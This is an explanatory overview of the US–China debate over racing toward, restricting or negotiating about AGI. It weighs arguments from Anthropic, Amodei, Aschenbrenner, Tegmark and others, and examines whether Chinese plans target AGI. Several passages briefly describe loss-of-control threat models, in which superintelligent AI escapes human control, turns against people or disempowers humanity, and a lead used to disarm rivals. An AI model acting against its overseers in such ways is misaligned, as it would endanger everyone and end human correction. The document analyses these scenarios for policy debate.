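# Whether to race, restrict or engage a rival country's advanced AI

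## What is the argument about, and what are the options?

The leading AI companies are trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that performs most cognitive tasks at least as well as the most competent humans. A state that had AGI well before anyone else might gain a great deal of military and economic power. Some writers think it could dominate every rival, a position they call a decisive strategic advantage. Governments and their advisers disagree about how a country should respond when a rival state may be on the way to AGI. It could try to get there first, try to hold the rival back, negotiate, or let the rival carry on. Nearly all of the literature concerns the United States and China. Writers in English mostly ask what the United States should do about China, while Chinese officials ask what China should do about the United States.

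Nobody knows when AGI will arrive. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) cites a 2023 survey of 2,778 experts, who gave even odds that AI would be able to outperform people on nearly all tasks by 2047. Forecasts have since moved much closer, and many researchers now expect AGI within a decade. A few maintain that it already exists.

### Terms

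A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. The lag is the time between one country's models reaching a level of capability and another country's models reaching it.

Compute is the processing power used to train and run AI models, and it comes mainly from specialised chips. For more than a decade, models have improved fairly predictably as developers used more of it. Unlike talent or ideas, compute comes from physical objects. The firms behind the most advanced chips are in the United States, Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands, according to *2028* (2026), a policy paper by Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models. A government with influence over those firms can keep chips and chipmaking machines from a rival through export controls, which ban sales abroad or require a licence for them.

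An open-weight model is one whose developer has published its trained parameters, the numbers that encode what it has learned, so anyone can run or modify it. The developer cannot recall the model, and users can remove its safeguards. Open weights also make a national lead less clear, because companies can use models developed in a rival country. For example, the American AI company Perplexity lets its subscribers use Kimi K2.5, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI.

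Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another to copy its abilities. A developer asks the stronger model a very large number of questions and trains its own model on the answers. The technique is ordinary, and the dispute is about using it on a competitor's model without permission. Anthropic accuses Chinese developers of opening thousands of fraudulent accounts to do this. The Los Angeles Times' *Beijing hits back at calls to curb China's AI development* (2026) reported that three US security agencies made a similar accusation in September 2026 and that China's Commerce Ministry called it groundless. Anthropic is a party to the dispute, since its models are among those the agencies named.

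Superintelligence is AI far more capable than any human. Many who expect AGI expect superintelligence to follow, perhaps quickly, because AGI could take over designing better AI. Superintelligence is also the stage at which they worry most about loss of control, where AI systems act against human intentions and people can no longer correct them.

"Superintelligence" has had a second meaning in the United States since September 2026. Donald Trump signed an executive order that tells federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence", as Business Today's *'AI is like fake news'* reported. The order keeps the old statutory definition, which covers machine-based systems that make predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives that humans set, and so probably includes spam filters. An American official who talks about winning at Super Intelligence may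 therefore mean the AI industry as a whole rather than machines that outthink humanity.

### Why these two countries

The argument centres on the United States and China, although Rendall and colleagues mention a 2020 count of 72 AGI research programmes in 37 countries. Few of those programmes have the money, staff and chips to work at the frontier, and Anthropic holds that China is the only country besides the United States with well-resourced, highly talented laboratories trying to reach it. Anthropic has a commercial interest in a strict policy towards Chinese competitors, but its critics rarely dispute that claim about China. The two states are also nuclear powers with a standing dispute over Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips, so a contest over AI would add to a conflict that could already lead to war.

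The main dates are these:

- July 2017: China's State Council published a national AI plan, which set the goal of making China the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030.
- October 2022: the US Commerce Department restricted sales to China of advanced AI chips and of equipment for making them.
- January 2025: DeepSeek, a company in Hangzhou, released R1, an open-weight model that came close to the best American reasoning models of the time on several tests. In the same month Trump made it US policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance", in an order printed in the Federal Register (2025), and commissioned an action plan.
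- July 2025: both governments published AI action plans within days of each other. The American one bore the title *Winning the Race*. Premier Li Qiang presented the Chinese one at a conference in Shanghai with a call for "global solidarity".
- May, September and November 2026: Trump and Xi Jinping met in Beijing, Washington and Shenzhen. They agreed to improve communication about AI risks, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US government announced rules to stop Chinese companies from using advanced American chips in overseas data centres.

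### Four responses

Racing means speeding up one's own AI development to reach AGI before the rival does. The clearest proposal came from the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, a body that advises Congress. In 2024 it recommended a programme to acquire AGI, modelled on the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. People often use the term more loosely. In an order reproduced in Ballotpedia's *Executive Order* (2025), Trump described the country as "in a race for global technology dominance". In a June 2026 order, The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, he credited the American lead partly to a refusal to burden the industry with regulation. Neither passage mentions AGI. In a 2025 essay for The Wire China, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and Kristy Loke describe how American developers invoke the race when they ask for power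 plants, an end to state regulation and access to copyrighted data.

Restricting means denying the rival the chips, machines, models or knowledge it needs to advance. Anthropic, a prominent advocate, wants the US government to stop chip smuggling, close off foreign data centres to Chinese developers, tighten the rules on chipmaking equipment and make unauthorised distillation clearly illegal. It believes these measures might allow the United States to lock in a lead of 12 to 24 months.

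Engaging can mean holding talks, sharing information or making agreements with the rival. A modest option is a channel for warning each other about serious AI incidents, which the two governments have agreed in principle to explore. Joint safety research would go further. The most ambitious options, listed by Rendall and colleagues, are a worldwide moratorium on frontier development and an international monopoly over advanced AI research, like the one American officials proposed for atomic energy in 1946.

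The remaining option is to leave the rival free to build. Hardly anyone defends it under that name. Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, comes fairly close in *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition* (2026), an issue of his ChinAI newsletter, where he doubts that the contest is urgent and that tighter chip controls are wise. But he worries about AI surveillance and welcomes safety talks, so he is better described as a sceptic about restriction. Governments also adopt parts of this option. The US government has allowed Nvidia, the largest American AI chip designer, to ship its H200 chips to China under certain conditions, and Nvidia profits from such sales.

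Most proposals are mixtures. Anthropic joins restriction to faster adoption of AI at home and to safety dialogue with Chinese experts, on the theory that talks go best when the United States has a large advantage. Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive of Meta, has called for steps that speed up American innovation and slow geopolitical rivals, which is racing and restricting in a single sentence. Colin Kahl, a former US under secretary of defense, and Jim Mitre of the RAND Corporation combine more still. In *Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think* they count five races with China:

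- to innovate
- to bring AI into national security agencies
- to bring it into the economy
- to supply the world's AI infrastructure
- to the bottom on safety, the one they hope both sides will avoid

They recommend plentiful compute and energy for American laboratories, strict export controls, and narrow cooperation with China on incidents and safety practice. Rendall and colleagues reject racing and would combine cooperation with safety measures that the United States takes on its own.

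The parts of a mixed policy can work against each other. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute told the Associated Press that the Chinese government faces an obvious question about what cooperation on frontier safety would look like with a country that is also cutting off its access to compute. Ding argues that if inspectors one day verify an AI agreement through devices built into chips, a government that has driven its rival to other suppliers will have lost part of its means of checking compliance. He accepts that the controls might be worth this loss, but criticizes Anthropic for not mentioning it.

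### What each position has to assume

Five factual claims come up again and again in these arguments:

1. The rival wants AGI.
2. It could get there.
3. Its lead would be worse than ours.
4. It is careless about safety.
5. The proposed policy would work.

No position needs all five in the same form.

| Claim | Racing | Restricting | Engaging | Leaving it free |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wants AGI | Needed, or there is nobody to beat | Useful; weaker AI may be reason enough | Not needed, though it adds urgency | Easier to defend if false |
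| Could get there | Needed | Needed, but only with foreign chips or models | Needed for the larger agreements to matter | Easier to defend if false |
| Lead worse than ours | Needed | Needed | Not needed | Must be false if the first two are true |
| Careless about safety | Strengthens the case if we are more careful | Strengthens the case | Must be open to change | Must be false if the rival could reach AGI |
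| Policy would work | We win, and avoid disaster on the way | Controls bite, and the rival cannot replace what it loses | The rival keeps its word, and others can check | The other three do more harm than good |

The first claim is easy to confuse with the weaker claim that a rival wants to lead in AI. Anthropic describes the Chinese Communist Party as highly motivated to make China the leading AI power. In reply to this kind of argument, Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke say that China does not appear to be racing to AGI, because its leaders have not made AGI a national target and care more about spreading existing AI through the economy. Both could be right, since a government can want the world's biggest AI industry without wanting a machine that matches the best human minds. That would weaken the case for racing more than the case for restriction, because Anthropic's argument rests largely on what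 the Chinese state could do with strong AI of any kind, such as automated surveillance, cyberattacks and drone swarms.

Restriction depends on a specific version of the second claim, that China can reach the frontier with American chips and models but not without them. The controls would fail if Chinese firms could soon make enough good chips of their own, and they would be pointless if China had no hope of catching up even with American technology.

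The third and fourth claims are separate, although advocates often treat them as one. A state that lost control of a superintelligent system would endanger everyone, whether it was well-meaning or despotic, so Rendall and colleagues can argue for engagement without first settling whose values are better. The case for racing also depends on our side handling the technology well, and they point out that an American monopoly on superintelligence could empower a dictator at home.

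All five depend on an assumption about timing. Anthropic expects transformative AI by 2028 and concludes that governments must act now. Ding replies that in January 2025 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave the date as 2026 or 2027, and that earlier general-purpose technologies such as electricity took decades to change armies and economies. If AI takes ten years or more to affect national power, he argues, the benefits of chip controls shrink and the drawbacks grow, such as a Chinese chip industry that no longer needs foreign suppliers. His point about the slipping date is fair. His historical argument is weaker if AI speeds up its own development, which electricity could not do. Ding's main evidence on that point is an OpenAI software project in which a team of three engineers had to spend every Friday cleaning up poor machine-written code. This is weak evidence for a forecast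 about a technology that was still improving fast.

### The same claims from the Chinese side

The word "ours" in the third claim means something different in each country. Amodei wrote in September 2026 that a Chinese lead in AI would put the United States and the world in grave danger. China's Commerce Ministry said that the United States was pursuing a "monopoly of the AI industry", and the state-run *Global Times* called his essay a "Cold War playbook". The foreign ministry said in Global Times' *AI should not be owned by major countries* (2026) that rivalry should not dominate AI.

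Chinese officials are most specific about military use. According to China Daily (2026), reporters asked the defence ministry's spokesman, Jiang Bin, in March 2026 about reports that the Pentagon was demanding unrestricted use of companies' AI and had used AI tools extensively in operations against Venezuela and Iran. Dawn's *China warns US AI military use can create 'Terminator' world* quotes him warning of "technological runaway" and of a future like the film *The Terminator*. The Chinese text in Tencent News' *人工智能军事应用应坚持由人主导、防止失控* adds that China opposes using an advantage in AI to seek absolute military hegemony. Earlier that month, the foreign ministry spokeswoman Mao Ning called the United States the leading source of instability in cyberspace (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson's Remarks on the U.S. Using AI to Empower Cyberattacks*, 2026).

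These statements come from a government with a stake in the dispute, as do the American ones. Anthropic reports that the Chinese military is itself buying commercial AI, including DeepSeek models that coordinate swarms of unmanned vehicles. Still, an official in Beijing who believed the five claims about the United States could easily support the first, because American companies announce that they are building AGI and the president has made dominance in AI official policy.

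Steps that one state takes for its own safety can look threatening to another, which responds in kind. Scholars of international relations call this a security dilemma. In *Beyond the AI 'race' metaphor*, a column in the Chinese state magazine *Beijing Review*, Edemilson Paraná (2026) argues that American restrictions push China towards self-reliance, and that China's advances then persuade Americans to restrict more. The Chinese government would like the restrictions lifted, so the magazine has a reason to print this account. However, Rendall and colleagues share the worry. They doubt that China is racing towards superintelligence now, but think it may feel compelled to start if Americans keep insisting that the race is under way.

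## Why do some developers want their own country to build AGI first?

The people who talk most about a race with China run AI companies, invest in them or advise the US government. Their case for building AGI first has four premises:

1. AGI will arrive soon, in years rather than decades.
2. The first country to have it will gain decisive power over the others, or at least an advantage that lasts.
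3. A rival will build it whether or not we do.
4. The rival would do worse things with it than we would.

The argument also assumes that the builders of AGI could control it, though its advocates state this less often. Amadori, Behrens and colleagues (2025) point out in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* that this belief divides people who favour a race from people who expect superintelligence to escape human control and wipe out or permanently disempower humanity. The two groups largely agree about how fast AI will improve and how powerful it will become. Andrea Miotti, a co-author of the paper, runs ControlAI, which campaigns against superintelligence.

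### How soon, and how much power

Dario Amodei has given the most detailed version of this argument. His January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology* describes "powerful AI" as a model that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, can work alone on a task for weeks, and can run as millions of copies at 10 to 100 times human speed. He thinks it could be one or two years away, though it might take considerably longer. His reasons are that models have improved steadily with more compute for a decade, and that AI already writes much of Anthropic's code, so each model helps build the next.

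Others give similar dates. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness* that AGI by 2027 was "strikingly plausible". In Meta's August 2026 essay *The Future is for Everyone*, Mark Zuckerberg expects people to be using superintelligence, by which he means AI beyond human capacity, within the next few years. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, has written that his company is confident it knows how to build AGI.

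The claim about power depends mostly on AI that improves AI. Amadori and colleagues reconstruct the reasoning as follows. Once AI systems do most of the research, human researchers no longer limit the pace of progress, and the systems may even ease a shortage of compute by designing better chips. The leading country has the best artificial researchers, so even a small lead grows until rivals cannot close it. That country then uses its AI to develop weapons such as drone swarms, missile defences that stop a nuclear strike, and cyberattacks that disable an enemy's ability to retaliate. These let it disarm its rivals, or threaten to, and make them shut down their AI programmes.

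Aschenbrenner believes that a lead of a few months could be decisive and would hold even against a nuclear power. Amodei is less sure. He suggests that powerful AI might find nuclear submarines, manipulate the people who operate the weapons or attack the satellites that detect launches, but he admits that none of this may prove feasible. He also thinks a country could take over others through surveillance and propaganda, with no clear point at which a nuclear response would make sense. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), he compares a country with powerful AI facing a rival three years behind to Second World War marines facing medieval swordsmen.

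There is some evidence, such as the coding Amodei describes, that AI speeds up AI research. Nobody has shown that this speedup produces a lead others cannot close, and the military claim is conjecture. The example of the marines illustrates what Amodei expects but adds no evidence for it.

Tarun Chhabra, Anthropic's head of national security policy, said in a 2025 ChinaTalk interview, *Tarun Chhabra on the Stakes of AI Competition*, that the company expected transformative capabilities within three years. He argued that even someone who puts the chance at 60 or 70 per cent ought to prepare for it as a matter of grand strategy. This seems a better argument than one based on a confident date, because it can still hold if the forecast is wrong.

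Zuckerberg is just as urgent, but his reasoning is harder to follow. Open Magazine's *Zuckerberg Warns China Could Overtake US in AI Race, Urges Faster Buildout* (2026) quotes him calling AI perhaps "the most competitive industry in history", in which companies absorb each other's breakthroughs within months. He also warns that a policy that slowed American models by even a month could put American leadership at risk. But if companies catch up that quickly, a month's lead would soon disappear. His warning makes sense only if a short lead can produce a lasting advantage, such as customers who stay or the runaway improvement that Aschenbrenner expects.

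### A rival that will build it anyway

Advocates often say that somebody is bound to build superintelligence. Max Tegmark, an MIT physicist who opposes the race, describes a camp within the AI safety community that argues that because superintelligence is inevitable, its own side had better build it. The claim of inevitability matters because it rules out the option of nobody building it.

Advocates of building AGI first often offer thin evidence that a rival country is trying to build it. In a *Washington Post* article of July 2024, Altman cited Vladimir Putin's remark that the winner of the AI race would rule the world, and China's aim of leading the world in AI by 2030 (reproduced in OODA Loop, 2024). Neither shows that either country had decided to build AGI. Aschenbrenner was more careful. He wrote in 2024 about what would happen "if and when" the Chinese Communist Party mobilised for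 AGI, which implies that he did not think it had yet.

In November 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission called for a Manhattan Project for AGI. GovAI's *Export Controls and Export Promotion* describes the aim as reaching AGI before China, and notes that Stargate, a plan to put $500 billion of private capital into American AI infrastructure and energy, followed two months later. So far the United States has pursued speed mainly through companies, without a wartime-style state programme. In January 2025 Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI and since moved to Meta, took out a full-page newspaper advertisement telling Trump that America must win the "AI war".

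Anthropic says that Chinese laboratories have the talent, energy and data to compete but not enough compute, and that they stay close by evading US export controls and distilling American models. If that is right, China might not be able to build AGI first without American chips and models, and cutting off its access to them would do more good than speeding up American development.

### What a rival would do with it

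*Sam Altman issues call to arms* (Ma, 2024) reported that Altman described a choice between "democratic AI" and "authoritarian AI". He wrote that authoritarian governments with a lead in AI would keep its benefits to themselves to cement their power. They would also, he said, force American and other companies to hand over user data, find new ways to spy on their own citizens, and build new cyberweapons. He proposed a coalition led by the United States. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman warns of authoritarian AI future*, he wanted stronger security measures, more physical infrastructure, a trade policy for AI and new international norms. He told Axios (2024) that Washington was not taking the matter seriously enough. AI well short of AGI could cause all the harms Altman listed, so they are more a reason to keep a general lead in AI than to reach AGI first.

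Amodei argues that more powerful AI would make a dictatorship worse. Today's autocrats need people to carry out their orders, and people sometimes refuse to do terrible things. Autonomous weapons would not refuse, and an AI able to read everyone's messages could list everyone who disagreed with the government. He ranks the Chinese Communist Party as the top danger because China combines strong AI, an autocratic government and an existing surveillance state. Democracies with strong AI come second, and AI companies, including his own, come fourth. He would therefore ban domestic mass surveillance and mass propaganda in democracies too. Current Affairs still finds his view of international relations simplistic, with good democracies on one side and bad autocracies on the other.

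Zuckerberg makes a milder case. The Nightly's *What you need to know from Mark Zuckerberg’s 6500-word vision* quotes him promising American communities "greater prosperity and security" if the United States and its allies lead. That gives Americans much more reason than people elsewhere to want that lead.

### A coalition of democracies

*Machines of Loving Grace* (Amodei, 2024) proposes a plan for winning the race. A coalition of democracies would secure its supply chain, scale up AI quickly and keep chips and chipmaking equipment from its adversaries. It would use AI to gain military superiority and share the benefits with countries that supported it, much as the United States shared civilian nuclear technology under the Atoms for Peace programme. As more countries joined, the remaining adversaries would become isolated, until they were better off giving up the contest. Amodei hoped for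 an "eternal 1991", a lasting version of the period after the Soviet Union collapsed, when democracies had no serious rival. *The Hopium Wars* (Tegmark, 2024) quotes the plan at length and then attacks it.

Chinese leaders are unlikely to find 1991 an attractive model. *Amodei's AI Plan To Democratize China*, an article in the *Journal of Political Risk*, suggests that such a powerful coalition could secure democratic reforms in autocracies as well as better behaviour abroad. In Amodei's more conciliatory version of June 2026, each member would keep full authority over its own affairs, and he would like the whole world to join eventually. But members would have to reject AI-powered repression, so the present Chinese government could join only if it changed a great deal.

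Amodei also wants rules for the coalition's own companies. In the same essay, he calls for compulsory outside testing of the most powerful models for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research that could make the others worse. A government could block the release of a model that failed.

Anthropic's *2028* paper, from May 2026, makes a shorter-term version of the coalition argument. The company says that an advantage in compute compounds, because more compute allows more experiments, which lead to better algorithms. It hopes for an American lead of 12 to 24 months. With that lead, China would have no equivalent of a breakthrough American model from 2028 until 2029 or 2030, and democracies could use that time to set rules for AI.

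The paper itself speaks of a race in places, but Anthropic warns that the word can mislead, because it suggests a finish line after which one side has won for good. It describes a continuing competition on four fronts:

- intelligence, meaning who develops the most capable models
- domestic adoption, meaning who puts AI to best use in business and government
- global distribution, meaning whose chips, data centres and models the rest of the world runs on
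- resilience, meaning who stays politically stable through the economic upheaval

It ranks intelligence highest, because it expects the best models to drive adoption and sales too, and it mentions resilience only briefly.

The paper also argues that a comfortable lead would improve safety, because in a close race companies feel pressure to release models before testing them properly, and governments hesitate to regulate. Chhabra had made a similar point about national security when he said that "we shouldn't try to make this a close race". The argument depends on American companies using the extra time for safety, though they also compete with one another.

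Anthropic supports its case with two imagined versions of 2028, one where Washington tightens its policy and one where it does not. In the second, Chinese models are still a few months behind American ones, but China gains because its government adopts AI faster, its military hackers use it well, and Huawei and Alibaba sell cheap data centres to poorer countries. Yet Anthropic puts the American lead in 2026 at "at least several months", roughly the same gap. The bad version is therefore a warning that China could gain while slightly behind, and it does little to show that the first country to reach AGI wins. Both versions also omit the obvious possibilities that China catches up despite tighter controls, or that an American company loses control of its own system, a danger that Amodei's essays discuss at length.

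### Accelerationists

Accelerationists think AI should develop as fast as possible and that attempts to slow it do more harm than good. Their online movement is called effective accelerationism, or e/acc. Its supporters often agree with Altman or Amodei that America should hurry, but their main reason is a belief in technology and growth, and China is secondary.

In *Why AI Will Save the World* (June 2023), the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen argues that the greatest risk of AI is that China will dominate it, because the Communist Party would use AI to control its population and then export that system. He adopts Ronald Reagan's line on the Cold War, that we win and they lose, and would try to win by letting American companies, large and small, build as fast as they can. Most of the essay is about fears at home. He says that AI has no will of its own and will not decide to kill anyone,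 and that some of the companies asking for regulation want protection from competitors. His argument for beating China does not depend on AGI being near, or on our being able to control a superintelligence, since he does not think AI could want anything.

When DeepSeek released R1, Andreessen called it AI's Sputnik moment. He also called it a gift to the world because its weights were open, so he seems to care about AI spreading, whoever builds it, and not only about America winning.

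Guillaume Verdon, a physicist who founded e/acc and posts as Beff Jezos, holds a more sweeping view. Tegmark quotes him describing himself as a post-humanist and his movement as having "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate", which means it welcomes intelligence in machines as much as in human brains. This view gives no obvious reason to prefer American machines to Chinese ones. Tegmark also counts Andreessen as a supporter, citing his remark that AI is "gloriously, inherently uncontrollable". That is thin evidence, since Andreessen welcomes AI in his 2023 essay as a tool that people own and control.

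People who want America to win can support export controls, but anyone who wants nobody held back has to oppose them, along with regulation at home. Zuckerberg shares much of the accelerationist mood. Quartz (2026) reported his view that the benefits of spreading AI widely outweigh the risks "by quite a margin", and he told Axios (2026) that centralisation worried him more than any of the specific risks others discuss. But he supports the controls on advanced chips because he thinks they have slowed foreign laboratories, which puts him with the people who want America to win.

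Meta's products complicate Zuckerberg's case for withholding chips from China. Nolan (2026), in *Meta launches new open-weight AI models*, reported that Meta released the Muse Glimmer family on the same day as his essay and designed the models to run on a laptop. Developers in China can therefore use them without those chips.

### Is there anything to win?

*Most Technologies Aren't Races*, a 2023 post on Scott Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten, argues that developing a technology first usually doesn't bring lasting dominance. Electricity made Thomas Edison rich, but it did not give his descendants power over the world, and every developed country now has it. The same is true of cars and computers. Nuclear weapons were different because a country either has them or does not. Alexander thinks AI is more like the stealth bomber. When the United States built one, its enemies had slightly worse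 planes, and he expects a country two years behind in AI to have slightly worse AI.

He allows for one main exception, in which AI improves itself so fast that a country six months behind could find overnight that its rival has fusion power and starships. Countries really would be racing to reach that point first. But nobody would have time to check whether such a system still did what its makers wanted, and everyone he knows who expects such a sudden change also expects it to end in disaster. He concludes that second place is no reason to panic if AI is an ordinary technology, and that people who expect an overnight leap should worry about control first. He complains that many people dismiss the danger because AI is ordinary, yet refuse any delay because the race is vital.

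This argument works well against people who hold both views, but Amodei holds neither. He expects fast improvement over several years, takes loss of control seriously, and thinks the odds of avoiding it are good. A temporary lead can also matter. Anthropic says that if a Chinese laboratory had been first to build a model like Claude Mythos Preview, which finds software vulnerabilities and combines them into attacks, the Chinese state could have used it against American infrastructure before anyone else had it. Even a few months' lead would help, because defenders need time to repair their software. Mythos Preview helped Firefox's developers fix more security bugs in one month than in all of 2025.

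A head start in finding bugs is still far from world domination. Alexander doubted the overnight leap partly because compute limits how fast AI can improve, and Anthropic's China policy depends on compute being scarce. The company replies that scarcity favours whoever owns the chips. That may well be true, but it suggests the lead would grow over years, giving others time to respond.

Kahl and Mitre accept that there is a race to AGI but object to treating it as the only race. They argue that as more countries get access to frontier models, being first may matter less than using the technology well, and that the United States could reach the frontier first and still lose the wider competition with China. They think China has structural advantages in using AI. It installs more industrial robots than any other country, it has factories that run around the clock without workers, and its government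 can move commercial technology into the military quickly, while American security agencies struggle to buy the latest models.

Anthropic largely accepts this, since adoption and global distribution are two of its four fronts. The remaining disagreement, over how much the best model is worth, affects policy. Kahl and Mitre quote David Sacks, the White House AI adviser, as saying that the United States is winning if 80 per cent of the world uses American technology. By that standard, selling American chips abroad is a way to win. Amodei compares selling chips to China with selling nuclear weapons to North Korea and then boasting that Boeing made the missile casings.

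### What the winner does next

In *‘Winning’ AI Arms Races*, the pseudonymous essayist Gwern considers what would happen if the United States reached AGI a year or two before China. Xi Jinping would realise his mistake and order a crash programme, which would go faster than the American one because everyone would know that AGI was possible and could steal or imitate much of the method. The American government would have perhaps a year. It could use hackers to sabotage the Chinese programme, bomb it, share the technology to buy China off, or enjoy rapid growth until China caught up. Gwern doubts that a real government would do anything that would make the lead permanent, and does not accept "ask the AGI" as a plan.

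The essay draws a comparison with the original Manhattan Project, which aimed to beat Hitler to the bomb and continued after it was clear that neither Germany nor Japan had a serious rival project. By getting the bomb, the Americans ensured that the Soviet Union would want one.

Aschenbrenner would offer China a deal once it is clear that the United States will win. The United States would promise not to interfere in Chinese affairs and would share the peaceful benefits of superintelligence, and China would accept limits on its own AI and common safety rules. He expects China to agree because it would know that it had lost. This plan is more definite than anything in Anthropic's paper, but China would have to trust a promise from a country that could soon overpower it. China might also try to sabotage the American programme before it believed that it had lost, as Aschenbrenner himself fears.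 The coalition Amodei proposed in 2024 would have made a deal harder because it aimed to promote democracy, whereas Aschenbrenner promises to leave China's government alone.

Another possible answer is that the rival never catches up. Amodei worries that China could gain a runaway advantage, and such an advantage would work equally well for the United States. But the winner would then have to decide whether and how to keep every other country permanently behind. Anthropic says only that a lead would let democracies set the rules and bargain from strength. It also says the competition has no finish line. If so, the United States would have to renew its lead indefinitely and would face Gwern's question again every year.

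### A race that both sides lose

Tegmark thinks no human would win a race to AGI. He calls it a suicide race because both sides lose if either finishes, whereas the winner of an ordinary arms race ends up better off than the loser. His main reason is that developers are closer to building AGI than to knowing how to control it. He argues that much of what companies call alignment trains models not to say bad things rather than giving them good aims. He also expects that if the West races, China will too, and that both will cut corners on safety.

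Tegmark proposes that countries keep developing what he calls tool AI, meaning controllable systems built for specific purposes such as medical research or safer driving. Each country would set safety standards for AI as it does for drugs and aircraft. Governments would not let developers build AGI until they could show in numbers how unlikely a disaster was. He thinks that the United States and China would each do this for their own protection, without a treaty, and could then press other countries to follow.

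Amodei rejects the premise that disaster is likely. He agrees that AI systems are unpredictable and that a model could turn against people, but he thinks arguments that this must happen rely too much on theory and too little on experience with real models. Tegmark acknowledges that the coalition's advocates see the same danger and differ from him mainly in expecting to stay in control. He challenges them to publish a plan for controlling AGI, which is a fair demand of companies that intend to build it.

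His own proposal is also incomplete, because he says little about what the United States should do if it adopts strict standards and China does not. He relies on national self-interest to prevent this, and believes China would race mainly because the West did. Aschenbrenner could reply that a government that expected AGI to bring it dominance would see its interest differently. Both men are guessing how China's leaders would weigh that dominance against the danger.

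## Is China trying to reach AGI first?

The case for racing depends on China's government trying to build AGI. American cabinet members talk as if it obviously is. In a clip that Brookings' *The Beijing Brief* (2026) replayed, the interior secretary, Doug Burgum, says that the United States "cannot lose to China in the AI arms race".

### What a state race would look like

*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) defines a country as racing if its actions on frontier AI are motivated mainly by the wish to reach AGI before anyone else. Such a country would avoid rules that slow its own developers and would try to slow its competitors.

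Outsiders cannot observe motives directly, but four things would be good evidence of a state race:

- an explicit goal of building AGI, in plans that officials have to carry out
- money and compute concentrated on a few projects
- secrecy about methods and results
- state control over the researchers

The Manhattan Project had all four, although the public learned of its goal only afterwards. A secret Chinese programme might not appear in published plans either, so finding little about AGI in those plans is weak evidence by itself that no such programme exists. The other three would be harder to hide, because a frontier project needs a huge number of chips, a lot of electricity, and well-known researchers, whose papers would suddenly stop appearing.

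All four concern the state. Chinese companies could try to build AGI without any of them, much as American companies are doing.

### AGI in the state's plans

Much of the argument about China's plans is over the meaning of one term, 通用人工智能. It can mean AGI, in the sense of a machine that matches the best human minds, or "general-purpose AI", a system that handles many kinds of task rather than just one, as older systems did. Chatbots are already general-purpose AI in this second sense.

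The dispute goes back to the State Council's 2017 plan, translated into English in DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017). Jamestown Foundation's *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing’s AI Strategy* (October 2025) notes that the plan's definition of new-generation AI includes "data-driven general artificial intelligence", and treats this as a sign that AGI was part of the programme from the beginning. This inference holds only if "general" meant human-level in 2017, and in any case, mentioning a branch of research falls short of setting a goal.

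The term came up again in spring 2023, a few months after the release of ChatGPT, when the Politburo, the Communist Party's leading body, stressed the development of 通用人工智能. ChinaTalk's *An anon asks the question* (April 2025) stages a debate about this between a believer, who thinks China is racing to AGI, and a sceptic. The believer argues that the leaders must have meant human-level machines, because everybody was talking about AGI at the time. The sceptic replies that the party press usually explains big announcements. A couple of months later, an article in *People's Daily* contrasted the term with specialised AI, described systems that can do several tasks, and said the technology was at an early stage. The sceptic's argument is stronger, because the article shows how the Party wanted officials to understand the phrase.

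Chinese officials seem to have had a modest idea of what AGI means. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology put AGI on a funding list with humanoid robots, brain-computer interfaces and the metaverse, and the projects it described were data centres with 1,024 chips. Beijing, Anhui and Guangdong also announced AGI initiatives, but the details were mostly about health care, government services, city management and self-driving cars. The best counterexample is Gao Wen, a laboratory director who once briefed Xi Jinping on AI. He wrote in *People's Daily* in February 2025 that the world was moving from weak AI to strong AI, and called AI a commanding height in the competition between great powers.

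In August 2025 the State Council (2025) issued its "AI Plus" policy, which is mainly about adoption. The State Council aims for more than 70 per cent of a loosely defined market to use smart devices and AI agents by 2027, and more than 90 per cent by 2030. It aims for China to be a "smart society" by 2035. The policy covers science, industry, consumption, welfare, government and international cooperation, and includes details such as smart tractors and help with elderly care. The paragraph on AI models calls for more efficient training, better handling of complex tasks and research along several paths, and does not mention AGI. Another paragraph calls for breakthroughs in "ultra-large-scale" computing clusters, which would help anyone trying to build AGI but would also support the other uses of AI that the policy promotes.

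China's current five-year plan, for 2026 to 2030, mentions AGI. Five-year plans carry more weight than most Chinese documents, and DigiChina's *Forum* (2026) describes this one as a central guide for policy through 2030. According to Xinhua's *China to advance smart economy, promote digital, intelligent development* (2026), the draft said China would "explore development paths of artificial general intelligence". The phrase follows a list of other technologies to encourage, including AI agents and robots. Trivium China's *15th Five-Year Plan puts AI at center of digital economy agenda* (2026) calls the plan the first consequential national policy document to mention AGI. Trivium evidently does not count the 2017 wording that Jamestown relies on.

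The translation is disputed here too. *China declares AGI development to be a part of 5-year plan*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gives the Chinese text, which uses the same term as the Politburo. One reader replied that "general-purpose AI" would be a better translation. However, Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency, chose "artificial general intelligence" for foreign readers, so American hawks did not invent the stronger translation. The verb matters more than the noun, because to "explore development paths" is a much weaker commitment than to build something. The clause also gives no date, budget or measure of success, while the AI Plus policy sets percentages and deadlines for adoption.

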